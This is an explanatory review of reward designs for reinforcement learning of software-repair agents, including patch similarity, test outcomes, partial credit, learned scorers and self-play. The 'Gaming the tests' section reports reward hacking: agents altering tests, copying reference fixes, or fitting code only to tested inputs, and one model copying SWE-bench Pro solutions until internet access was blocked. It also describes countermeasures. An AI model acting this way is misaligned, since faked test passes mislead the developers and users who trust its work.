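NVIDIA kept an execution-free reward for the next model in this series but no longer relied on it alone. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) describes two stages of training for software repair. In the first, the model writes a patch in a single response and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges its quality. This stage runs no tests because, according to the paper, most of the training issues have no working environment. In the second, the model works as an agent in real repositories and tests determine the reward.

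In the first stage, NVIDIA excluded any issue where none of the 16 patches scored above 0.5, because such issues made training less stable. The instability may be partly because GRPO magnifies small score differences.

The first stage raised the resolve rate from 41.9% to 44.3% in Agentless Mini, where the model only has to write the patch. In OpenHands, a scaffold where the model explores the repository and runs commands, the rate rose from 49.8% to 50.8%. The OpenHands gain is small enough to be chance, so there is little evidence that training the model to write single patches made it a better agent.

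NVIDIA trained the larger Nemotron 3 models on complete rollouts, using tests as the reward. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes writing a patch in a single response as preparation for that stage, but doesn't specify how NVIDIA scored the patches. It also describes a method that rewards similarity separately for each action.

*PivotRL* (NVIDIA, 2026) starts from records of a successful agent's work. At one step in a record, it has the model propose several next actions and rewards those equivalent to what the successful agent did. It checks equivalence with a text comparison, a fixed rule or a small judge model, depending on the task.

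Exact matching was again too strict. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, a model trained to match the recorded action exactly scored 57.3%, slightly below the 58.4% it scored when trained by plain imitation. Accepting equivalent actions, and training only on steps where the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, raised the score to 63.8%.

On SWE-bench Verified, PivotRL raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 19.1% to 32.7%, but imitating the same records raised it to 37.4%. However, across the four kinds of task in the study, imitation lowered scores in unrelated areas such as mathematics by an average of 9.5 points, while PivotRL left them almost unchanged.

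By June 2026, single-action training had become an intermediate step. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a specialist model for software engineering that learned first by imitation, then with PivotRL, and finally from hidden tests on complete rollouts. The main model then learned from this specialist. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October, describes the next version, for which NVIDIA dropped single-action tasks and trained the corresponding specialist only on complete rollouts in which the agent could run the code.

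## Test outcomes as a training reward

Two patches that behave the same way get the same test results even if their code differs, so the correct Patch A for `last_n` can earn a full reward. Developers use test results to choose rollouts for imitation and as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model also learns from failed rollouts.

If Patches A, B and C are the three rollouts in a group, the tests for n = 0 and n = 2 accept A and C. Supervised training would keep both, and the model would learn to write the faulty Patch C as readily as the correct Patch A. With GRPO, the advantages depend on the tests:

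| Tests | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0 and n = 2 | +0.71 | −1.41 | +0.71 |
| n = 0, n = 2 and n = 5 | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| n = 0 with the wrong expected result, and n = 2 | −0.71 | +1.41 | −0.71 |

Adding the n = 5 test doubles Patch A's advantage and makes Patch C's negative. It also halves the penalty for Patch B, because Patch C now fails too. In the last row, the n = 0 test is toxic because it expects the whole list. The update then favours the patch that leaves the bug in place, almost exactly as text similarity did.

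### Imitating the rollouts that pass

A rollout can pass the tests and still be a poor example to imitate, because the agent may have read the same file repeatedly or made edits that it later undid. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models on successful rollouts by stronger models, and then on shortened rollouts. They made the shortened rollouts by generating several possible actions at each step and keeping the most useful, as judged by a checker with access to the relevant tests and the location of the fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the shorter examples raised the resolve rate from 33.6% to 37.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 56.4% to 59.2% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The trained agents also generated 22% and 29% fewer tokens, respectively.

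In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead weighted 5,061 training examples from 230 SWE-bench Verified issues. A patch got full weight only if it passed the hidden tests and also did well in the agent's own checks. Patches with weaker evidence got a weight of 0.6 or 0.25, and rollouts that explored more of the code or took fewer steps got a bonus. On the other 270 issues, training raised the resolve rate from 31.9% to 35.2%, compared with 33.7% when all examples had equal weight. Weighting therefore resolved only about four more issues than equal weights did, a difference that could be due to chance.

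Imitation can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The same reinforcement learning added 4.0 points to Mohsin and colleagues' original model but 7.8 points to the one first trained by imitation.

### From DeepSWE to Nemotron 3.5 Super

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) showed early on that reinforcement learning from test results could train an agent without imitation. The reward was 1 if a patch passed a sample of the issue's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Training the open model Qwen3-32B for 200 steps on 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues it resolved from 23% to 42%. The run took six days on 64 GPUs. The team also tried starting from four models that had imitated Claude, but none improved after 100 steps.

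The DeepSWE team noticed that rewarding passing patches could reinforce unnecessary edits. An agent might fix the bug in its first ten steps but, instead of submitting the patch, edit unrelated files until it ran out of time. If the patch still passed, the reward reinforced those edits too, and training could eventually collapse. The team therefore ignored rollouts that hit a limit on time, length or steps, and trained only on those in which the agent submitted its patch.

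In *KIMI-DEV*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to write both patches and tests within a fixed workflow. A patch received a reward of 1 if it passed all the hidden tests. A generated test received a reward of 1 if it failed before the gold patch was applied and passed afterward. Kimi-Dev resolved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues when it used 40 tests to choose among 40 patches, and 48.0% with one patch and one test.

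Yang and colleagues preferred test results to patch similarity as a reward because they expected fewer shortcuts and better solutions. Kimi-Dev scored well above SWE-RL's 41.0%, but it started from a different model and was first trained on about 150 billion tokens, largely from GitHub issues and code changes. The comparison therefore does not show how much the reward contributed.

Both results are now far below the best agents' scores. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, November 2026) reported gains for a model that already resolved most of its main benchmark. Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks. Each task pairs a real repository with a change request written by an expert, and the reward is 1 only if every hidden test passes. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

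The original and trained models ran on the same tasks in the same scaffold. DeepSWE in the table is a benchmark of new features, unrelated to the agent of that name. The new tasks come from repositories kept out of training. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons.

| Evaluation | Before | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9% | 92.1% | +5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
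| SWE-bench Pro V2, repeated | 86.6% | 91.8% | +5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| DeepSWE benchmark | 27.9% | 32.6% | +4.7 (−0.7 to 9.8) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.3% | 72.8% | −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.8) |
| New tasks, medium effort as in training | 31.1% | 39.7% | +8.6 (6.4 to 10.8) |
| New tasks, full effort | 35.4% | 37.8% | +2.4 (−0.2 to 5.1) |

In the main result, which covers 635 tasks with two attempts each, training removed about 40% of the failures on SWE-bench Pro V2. A second evaluation of the same trained model found the same gain. The uncertainty intervals come from resampling tasks, so neither they nor the second evaluation show how much the result would differ if the training were repeated.

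The gain also did not carry over to SWE-bench Verified. This may be because experts wrote the training requests and revised the instructions in Pro V2, while SWE-bench Verified uses the original issues.

The trained model checked its work more often. On Pro V2, it wrote its own test or scratch file in 32.6% of attempts, up from 14.3% before training. In one task for Element Web, a chat program, the original model looked up a setting under the wrong name. It ran the existing tests, which never used the new setting, and reported success. The trained model made the same mistake, but it wrote a temporary test, saw it fail and corrected the lookup. But the trained model also generated about twice as many tokens per attempt on this benchmark.

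### Groups that teach nothing

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate how often all the rollouts in a group pass or all fail, which leaves every advantage at zero. If each rollout passes with probability q, then for a group of G rollouts

- chance of no signal = q^G + (1 − q)^G

| Chance that a rollout passes | Groups of eight with no signal |
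|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% |

A strong agent wastes rollouts on easy issues, just as a weak agent does on hard ones. Together AI found that training on SWE-Gym or SWE-smith instead of R2E-Gym brought little improvement, and that often no rollout in a group succeeded.

Developers can avoid these groups by choosing issues of suitable difficulty. Yang and colleagues set aside issues that the model failed in all 16 trial attempts, then brought them back once it was doing well on the rest. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, filled each training step with 16 groups whose rewards were not all equal. With a pass/fail reward and eight rollouts per group, filling a step this way takes about 225 rollouts if each has a 10% chance of passing and about 380 if each has a 5% chance, compared with 128 if no groups are discarded.

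Choosing issues this way does not help rank patches that pass. If a group contains only Patches A and C, both pass the tests for n = 0 and n = 2 and get an advantage of zero, so training on this group does not discourage the wrong one.

### Partial credit

Rewarding the fail-to-pass rate can distinguish between patches that all fail, but it can also favour the wrong one. In a group with only Patches B and C, for example, Patch C's perfect fail-to-pass rate would give it an advantage of +1, even though it fails a pass-to-pass test. Mehta and colleagues prevent this with the same rule as SWE-EVO's Fix Rate, which gives 0 if any pass-to-pass test fails. Both patches then get 0, so the model again learns nothing from the group.

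Partial credit is more useful for tasks with many separate requirements. Mehta and colleagues used their reward to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks. The training also included 700 command-line tasks, where the reward was the share of an expert's checks that the result met. The model's resolve rate rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. Before training, its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the fail-to-pass tests, so there was plenty of partial success to reward. These scores do not separate the effect of partial credit from that of the new tasks.

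In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of partial credit, but on programming-contest problems. They trained each model once with a pass/fail reward and once with the share of tests passed as the reward, keeping everything else the same. RLOO in the table is a method similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

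| Model and method | One attempt: pass/fail | One attempt: partial credit | Best of 16: pass/fail | Best of 16: partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

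"Best of 16" counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts passes every test. In the first of these runs, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage was gone by the end. Partial credit barely changed single-attempt scores, except with Qwen3-4B, where it lowered them. It lowered the best-of-16 score in every run.

The cause was that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A crude program that handles small inputs can pass many tests, while a nearly correct one with a single mistake can fail them all. For `last_n`, Patch A with a mistyped variable name would fail all three tests, yet the original faulty function passes two. Partly correct programs can therefore push the model in different directions, and the effects tend to cancel out. A shortage of different scores was not the cause, since the rewards took at least three values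 in 77.5% of the groups with any signal.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) also found that partial credit produced a smoother reward without raising the final solve rate. *Beyond Binary* (2026) attributes this to the large number of easy tests and gives each test its own weight. Li and colleagues tried giving harder tests more weight, but this did no better than a pass/fail reward.

These findings may not fully apply to repository tasks. A contest problem often has many tests that check the same behaviour on different inputs, whereas the tests for a large feature can cover separate requirements. When they do, passing nine of 12 tests is a better sign of real progress than it would be on a contest problem.

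### Staged rewards

Tao and colleagues at Microsoft Research use fixed reward levels instead of counting tests. In their system, ExecCritic, a test agent writes a test from the issue, and a repair agent writes a patch and can revise it up to five times after seeing the test output. The repair agent can't change the test. In training, one of the issue's real fail-to-pass tests takes the place of the generated test, and the final reward is:

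| Final patch | Reward |
|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | 0 |
| Fails the chosen test | 0.1 |
| Passes the chosen test but not the full set | 0.2 |
| Passes everything after revision | 1.0 |
| Passes everything on the first try | 1.5 |

If the chosen test is n = 0 and the full set includes n = 5, first-try versions of Patches A, B and C earn rewards of 1.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Their advantages are +1.41, −0.78 and −0.63, close to the pass/fail result. But in a group with only B and C, Patch C gets an advantage of +1, so these stages carry the same risk as partial credit without the pass-to-pass rule.

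The repair agent, based on Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, resolved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified before training. Tao and colleagues compared three ways of training it, then measured its first patches and its final patches after feedback from the same generated tests:

| Training | First patch | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repair training | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| With test feedback, no first-try bonus | 66.4% | 71.4% |
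| With test feedback and first-try bonus | 68.3% | 72.6% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training. Training with test feedback mainly helped the agent revise its patches, and the bonus seems to have stopped it from submitting weaker first attempts.

The same study measured how faulty tests affect training. Replacing the real fail-to-pass test with a generated one lowered the final resolve rate from 72.6% to 70.9%. The drop is modest, partly because a patch still had to pass the official tests to earn a reward of 1.0 or more. A correct patch that the generated test rejected earned only 0.1.

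### Rewarding good tests

An agent that writes better tests can catch more of its own mistakes. Feedback from the untrained test agent's tests lowered the untrained repair agent's resolve rate from 61.2% to 57.3%, while feedback from GPT-5.6 Sol's tests raised it to 65.3%.

Tao and colleagues therefore trained the test agent too. It earned a reward only when its tests failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch, and a larger one if they also separated correct patches from wrong ones. Imitation raised the share of tests that met the first two conditions from 22.2% to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. When the team skipped the imitation stage, the reward stayed low. They say this was because the untrained agent's submissions were so often invalid or earned zero that groups of them gave little training signal.

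Mohsin and colleagues reward one agent for both its patch and its test. Their system makes small changes to the agent's patch and uses the hidden tests to find the wrong variants. It also collects wrong patches from the other rollouts in the group. The agent earns credit for each wrong patch its test rejects.

For example, if the agent wrote Patch A, one variant could remove the call to `max`, which produces Patch C. For a three-item list, only a test with n = 4 or n = 5 would reject that variant, so the agent has a reason to write one. The test score can also distinguish between two rollouts whose patches both pass. Correctness has the largest weight, so a correct patch always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

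They compared three rewards from the same starting model, with equal numbers of rollouts and updates:

| Reward | Issues resolved | Precision of the agent's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Hidden tests only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Hidden tests and a score for the agent's test | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, with extra credit for the most useful checks within the test | 43.0% | 41.7% |

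Training with the full reward raised the resolve rate by 3.4 points over training on hidden tests alone, or about nine of the 270 issues, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The improvement in the agent's tests is clearer. On a fixed collection of patches, they accepted 12.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 22.0% after training on hidden tests alone, and they also accepted more of the correct ones. Putting less weight on correctness in the reward raised precision to 43.2% but lowered the resolve rate to 38.9%.

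### Scoring how the agent worked

Han and colleagues add a learned score for the whole rollout. A model writes a checklist for each issue, covering where the fix should go, what kind of edit it needs and whether the agent avoids repeated checks. Another model then gives the rollout a score s between 0 and 1. The reward is

- (1 − γ) × s if the tests fail
- γ + (1 − γ) × s if they pass

where γ is a constant between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.8, failed rollouts earn at most 0.2 and successful ones at least 0.8, so the learned score can only rank rollouts with the same test result. Suppose Patches A, B and C score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the tests accept A and C. Their advantages are +0.81, −1.41 and +0.60. Patch A now ranks above Patch C, but the model still learns to write C.

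On SWE-bench Verified, Han and colleagues compared this reward with a pass/fail reward from the same starting models:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Tests only | Tests and process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

Adding the process score raised the two models' results by 2.7 and 2.4 points and cut token use by about 10%. With tests alone, the smaller model scored lower than it had before training. Each of these score differences is at most 14 issues out of 500, so chance could explain much of any one of them, although the process score helped both models.

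The learned score can still be wrong about which steps helped. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) avoids a judge by returning the repository to an earlier point in the rollout, trying a different action and running the tests on the result. This shows more directly whether a step mattered, but each alternative requires additional execution in a real environment.

### Bugs made by the agent itself

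The agent can also make its own tasks of suitable difficulty. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) train one 32-billion-parameter model both to create bugs and to fix them. They give it a working repository, but no issues and no instructions for running the tests. To create a task, the model finds out how to run the tests, breaks some code and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it.

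The repair attempt earns +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise. If a fraction s of the attempts succeed, the bug itself earns

- −1 if it fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

A bug that one of eight attempts fixes therefore earns 0.78, while a bug that all eight fix earns −0.8. This discourages bugs that would give every repair attempt zero advantage. Surprisingly, it made almost no difference compared with rewarding any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suggest that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the model to learn what makes a bug difficult.

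The kind of bug mattered more. When simply asked for bugs, the model often changed a single line, such as replacing one number with another. It learned more from bugs made by removing substantial code or undoing past changes. Self-play with a mixture of these two methods raised the resolve rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. It consistently outperformed ordinary training that used the same environments but took issues and tests from human sources. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play worked less well, which suggests that the model benefits from making new bugs as it improves.

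### Gaming the tests

Any agent that learns from test results may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. It might alter the tests, copy the developers' fix or write code that handles only the tested inputs. One leading model often copied reference solutions on SWE-bench Pro until Dan and colleagues blocked internet access. This benchmark result does not show how often copying happens in training, but rewarding passed tests would reinforce it.

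Developers can block some shortcuts without changing the reward. Wei and colleagues restore the original test files before grading and delete the repository's Git history, which could reveal the fix. Mehta and Chen block network access during training and run the hidden tests in a fresh environment. Tao and colleagues instead use the reward, giving none to a patch that changes the tests.

These measures don't stop an agent from writing code that fits incomplete tests. This risk applies directly to the self-play agent, because its instructions include the tests that its repair must pass. Its gains on SWE-bench Verified and Pro are reassuring because those benchmarks describe the problem in words and hide the tests, so code written only to fit visible tests would probably not have raised the scores.

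## Training runs that compare the signals directly

Agents have improved after training on patch similarity and after training on test results, but most of the evidence comes from separate papers, whose training setups rarely differ only in the reward. The survey by Li and colleagues treats the learning algorithm, the reward and the scaffold as separate design choices. Published systems differ in all three, and in their starting models and training data.

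Wang and colleagues report that their 14-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade model, trained on judged similarity, resolved 43.1% of SWE-bench Verified. This is slightly more than the 42.2% they give for DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter agent trained on test results. But DeepSWE improved far more, gaining 19 points compared with the Nemotron model's 3.5.

Neither comparison is fair. The Nemotron model had already gone through several other kinds of training, including one that rewarded it for passing tests on programming-contest problems. Another, which rewarded answers that people would prefer, raised its SWE-bench score by 4.3 points, more than the training on software repair did. SWE-RL's 41.0% is even harder to compare, because SWE-RL used tests to choose among 500 patches per issue, while the other two scores are for single attempts.

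### One model, four rewards

In December 2025, Shum and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, trained the same model with different rewards. They first trained a scorer, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 usable rollouts from the more than 400,000 they had collected.

They then trained an agent based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had already learned from example rollouts by imitation. It made 16 rollouts per issue, and the learning method computed advantages in the same way as GRPO. The four rewards were:

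- test results alone
- SWE-RM's score alone
- a hybrid of the two
- the score of a weaker, poorly calibrated scorer

With s as SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, the hybrid reward is

- 1 + s if the patch resolves the issue
- s if it does not
- −0.5 + s if the agent did not finish

A resolved issue therefore gets a reward of at least 1 and an unresolved one at most 1. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the tests accept Patches A and C for `last_n`, and that a scorer gives A, B and C 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Their advantages are +1.07, −1.34 and +0.27. Tests alone would give A and C +0.71 each, so the scorer shifts much of the credit from C, the faulty patch, to A, the correct one. For finished rollouts, this reward gives the same advantages as Han and colleagues' reward with γ = 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any difference in scale.

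On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with the hybrid reward resolved 54.8% of issues, and the one trained on tests alone resolved 51.8%. Training on SWE-RM alone brought faster progress at first but weaker progress later. The team also evaluated all four agents on three other issue benchmarks and on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks:

| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
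|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone on these benchmarks, while the weaker scorer produced a much worse agent.

The hybrid's advantage is less certain. Its three-point lead over tests alone on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 issues, and each agent tried each issue only once. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points. The hybrid also led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other four benchmarks, so luck in the evaluation probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Luck in training still could, because Shum and colleagues report only one training run per reward and all five benchmarks evaluate the same trained agents.

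The tests-only reward was also weaker than it could have been, because it used only fail-to-pass tests. Some of the hybrid's gain may come from making up for the missing pass-to-pass tests. The paper describes the test reward as 0 or 1, which suggests that only the hybrid penalised unfinished rollouts.

The hybrid has its largest effect on groups in which every rollout fails. Tests alone provide no training signal there, whereas the hybrid ranks the failures by their scores. If each rollout has a 5% chance of passing, all 16 fail in 44% of groups, and for finished rollouts in those groups the hybrid is equivalent to training on the scorer alone. The agent can therefore learn from hard issues, but the scorer has the most influence when no test result supports it.

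None of these runs used patch similarity. They show that a learned scorer trained on many test results can add to the signal from tests, but they give little evidence about whether a text comparison could do the same.

### Why two equally good choosers train differently

In earlier tests by Shum and colleagues, using two small scorers to choose patches raised the resolve rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points, respectively, but training collapsed when it used the second scorer.

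Take four rollouts on one issue, two of them correct:

| Rollout | Scorer 1 | Advantage | Scorer 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.09 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −1.53 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.65 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.6 | −0.22 |

Both scorers would choose the same correct patch. But training with Scorer 2 makes the other correct rollout much less likely and one of the wrong ones more likely.

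AUC, the chance that a correct rollout scores higher than a wrong one, measures this difference. A correct rollout can be paired with a wrong one in four ways here. Scorer 1 ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. Scorer 2 ranks two correctly, so its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Calibration is a separate property. A scorer is well calibrated if 70% of the rollouts that it scores at 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other score. To measure this, Shum and colleagues sort the rollouts into ten bands by score and compute

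- calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of rollouts in the band) × |average score − share correct|

Suppose ten rollouts each score 0.9 and six of them are correct, while another ten each score 0.2 and two are correct. The score is 0.3 higher than the fraction correct in the first group and equal to it in the second, so the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

The scorer that trained the agent well had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other scorer's and about a third of the calibration error. Each was trained on 20,000 rollouts. The better scorer's rollouts came from several agents and datasets, with two successes for every failure, while the other's came only from Claude and a single dataset, with one success for every four failures.

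Shum and colleagues argue that AUC and calibration both matter for training, but their case for calibration is weaker. Their derivation multiplies each update by the raw score, but the method they used first subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If Scorer 1 halved all its scores, it would be badly calibrated, yet every advantage in the table would stay the same. Yao and colleagues similarly prove that adding the same amount to every score for an issue has no effect once the trainer subtracts the mean. A calibration error does harm if it differs between rollouts on the same issue. It also matters in the hybrid reward, because the size of the scores determines how much they count relative to the fixed bonus for passing the tests.

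Calibration and AUC can also change separately. When Shum and colleagues trained scorers on one success per eight failures instead of two successes per failure, the calibration error on one agent's rollouts rose from 0.080 to 0.349. The AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778, and the resolve rate when choosing among 32 patches fell from 62.0% to 60.2%. They did not train an agent on two scorers that differed only in calibration. The weak scorer in their main comparison had a lower AUC and worse calibration than SWE-RM, and it was trained on 5,000 rollouts instead of about 100,000. Any of these differences could explain its bad results.

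A scorer can also lose accuracy on an unfamiliar agent. SWE-RM raised the resolve rate of Qwen3-Coder-Max, one of the models that supplied its training rollouts, from 67.0% to 74.6% by choosing among 32 patches. Yao and colleagues later tried it on rollouts from Nemotron 3 Ultra in another scaffold. Choosing among eight patches, it reached 61.6%, about a sixth of the way from a random choice (58.6%) to a perfect one (76.2%). Training also makes an agent's rollouts less like those its scorer learned from, so a scorer that works at the start may need retraining.

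### Similarity against a scorer trained on test results

No published experiment appears to have compared a model trained on patch similarity with the same model trained on live test results, with everything else equal. The closest experiment, in *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares similarity with a learned scorer.

They first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had passed the tests. They then sampled four patches per issue, ran the tests and trained a smaller model to predict the results. Its score was higher for patches that applied cleanly and passed a larger share of tests, and lower for large edits. They used this score as the reward for reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO that uses a second model to estimate advantages. In another run, the reward was instead the patch's BLEU similarity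 to the gold patch.

All the training issues were in Python. Defects4J, a set of 835 Java bugs, therefore tests whether the skill carries over to another language.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| Then BLEU similarity | 35.6% | 13.8% |
| Then the scorer trained on test results | 38.3% | 19.2% |

Training with similarity improved the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 12.2 points, about four-fifths of the 14.9 points gained with the scorer. Part of both gains may come from better formatting, since the training method also penalises malformed patches. On the Java bugs, the scorer added 4.3 points, while similarity slightly lowered the model's score.

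The Java result is the clearer of the two. If the results were independent, its 5.4-point gap would be about three standard errors, and the 2.7-point gap on SWE-bench Verified would be less than one. Both models attempted the same SWE-bench Verified issues, however, so that comparison is more precise than this estimate implies. Li and colleagues repeated the run with the scorer three times and found a spread of 0.3 points, but they don't report a spread for the similarity run.

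The choice of algorithm mattered almost as much as the choice of reward. With the same starting model and data, GRPO reached 36.1% on SWE-bench Verified, 2.2 points below PPO with the scorer. A reader comparing two papers that used different algorithms could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the reward.

Similarity gave weaker results partly because many correct fixes do not look like the gold patch. Li and colleagues found that for 41% of correct fixes, fewer than half of all the tokens in the fix and the gold patch appeared in both.

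The full BOOSTAPR system also has a second model that divides the reward among the edited lines, giving more to those that seem to have mattered. It learned this from the error messages of failed tests. Adding this model raised the scorer's results to 40.7% and 24.8%. It helped little when the reward came from BLEU similarity, raising those results only to 36.8% and 15.1%.

It is less clear what the scorer had learned. It is given the patch but not the issue, so it cannot check whether the patch fixes the reported bug. Adding the issue to its input lowered the full system's result from 40.7% to 39.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that a scorer given the issue learns to recognise easy issues instead of good patches. A scorer given only patches must rely on general signs of working code, which in this experiment were a better guide than similarity to the developers' wording.

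### Scoring unfinished work against testing finished work

Yao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a learned score and live tests after SWE-RM, in September 2026. They trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, on SWE-bench Verified. They split its 500 issues in three different ways, each with 250 for training, 50 for choosing the best version of the agent and 200 for final evaluation. One run used test results from full rollouts. Another stopped each rollout after 40 steps and had a model score it against a checklist for the issue. A third also used test results from full rollouts but updated the agent only on the first 40 steps, to check whether this restriction could explain any difference.

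| Training | Issues resolved (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% ± 0.8 |
| Tests, full rollouts | 49.7% ± 1.1 |
| Tests, learning from the first 40 steps | 49.8% ± 0.8 |
| Checklist score after 40 steps | 51.6% ± 0.9 |

The checklist leads tests by 1.9 points, with an interval of about 0.5 to 3.3. These intervals come from evaluating each trained agent eight times, so they don't reflect variation between training runs.

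The checklist scores agreed with the test results on only 60.9% of the pairs of rollouts where the tests gave different results, compared with 50% for guessing. By the AUC argument, a reward that ranks four in ten pairs incorrectly should train an agent poorly. But a rollout can be on the right track after 40 steps and still fail because of a later mistake, in which case the checklist may be a better guide to the early steps than the final test result.

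The checklist also provided a learning signal more often. Test results were identical within 34.3% of groups, which the trainer had to discard or replace, while the checklist method set aside only 9.9%. Losing groups matters more with only 250 training issues. Training on tests stopped improving after 128 to 256 steps, and more issues might have let it keep improving.

The checklists depended on earlier test results, and the team adjusted the checklists' weights to agree better with those results. In preliminary experiments, checklists that a weaker model wrote without those results could not match training on tests. The result therefore supports using test results to prepare a learned score, but gives no reason to expect a scorer built without them to do as well.

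### Execution first, scale or a hybrid

Masud and colleagues recommend tests as the main reward, supported by other signals, and warn against weighted sums in which a high score can offset a failed test. Shum and colleagues' hybrid only partly avoids this problem. A failed patch can never get a higher reward than a successful one, but it can still get a positive advantage. Suppose one of four rollouts passes with a score of 0.8 and the others fail with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The failed rollout that scored 0.9 gets an advantage of +0.25, so training makes the agent more likely to produce that patch again.

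A stricter rule would add the score only when the tests pass. All three failures would then get −0.58, but groups with no success would again provide no training signal. Shum and colleagues did not train an agent with this rule and report only one weighting of the two signals, so it is unknown whether the scores help more by ranking successes or by ranking failures.

The case for putting tests first is strongest when nobody has shown that the scorer is good. The agent trained with the weak scorer did 37% to 50% worse than the tests-only agent on the four additional benchmarks. Replacing tests with SWE-RM or the checklists did little or no harm, but both had been prepared using large numbers of test results. Masud and colleagues ask researchers to report how closely a score's ranking follows test results, and to watch for a reward that keeps rising while accuracy does not. These checks would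 help identify a bad scorer before a long training run.

Wang and colleagues chose judged similarity so they could train on more data. They did no matching run with test results as the reward, so their experiments do not show how much the model lost by giving up tests or gained from the extra data. BOOSTAPR gives a rough estimate of the loss, because it used the same issues for both rewards. Similarity scored 2.7 points lower than tests on Python and 5.4 points lower on Java. Training on more issues might make up the difference, but nobody has published a run that measures this.

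Even this approach depends partly on tests, because Kimi-Dev-72B, which judged similarity for Nemotron-Cascade, was trained using test results. Plain text similarity is the only reward in these studies that needs no tests at any stage, and in BOOSTAPR it did worse than the test-trained scorer.

The hybrid performed best in the only experiment that included it, but it needs the most infrastructure because it requires containers, tests and a scorer. The scorer must also handle very long rollouts. A version of SWE-RM with a 32,000-token limit could score only 12.5% of the rollouts, compared with 99.5% at 128,000 tokens.

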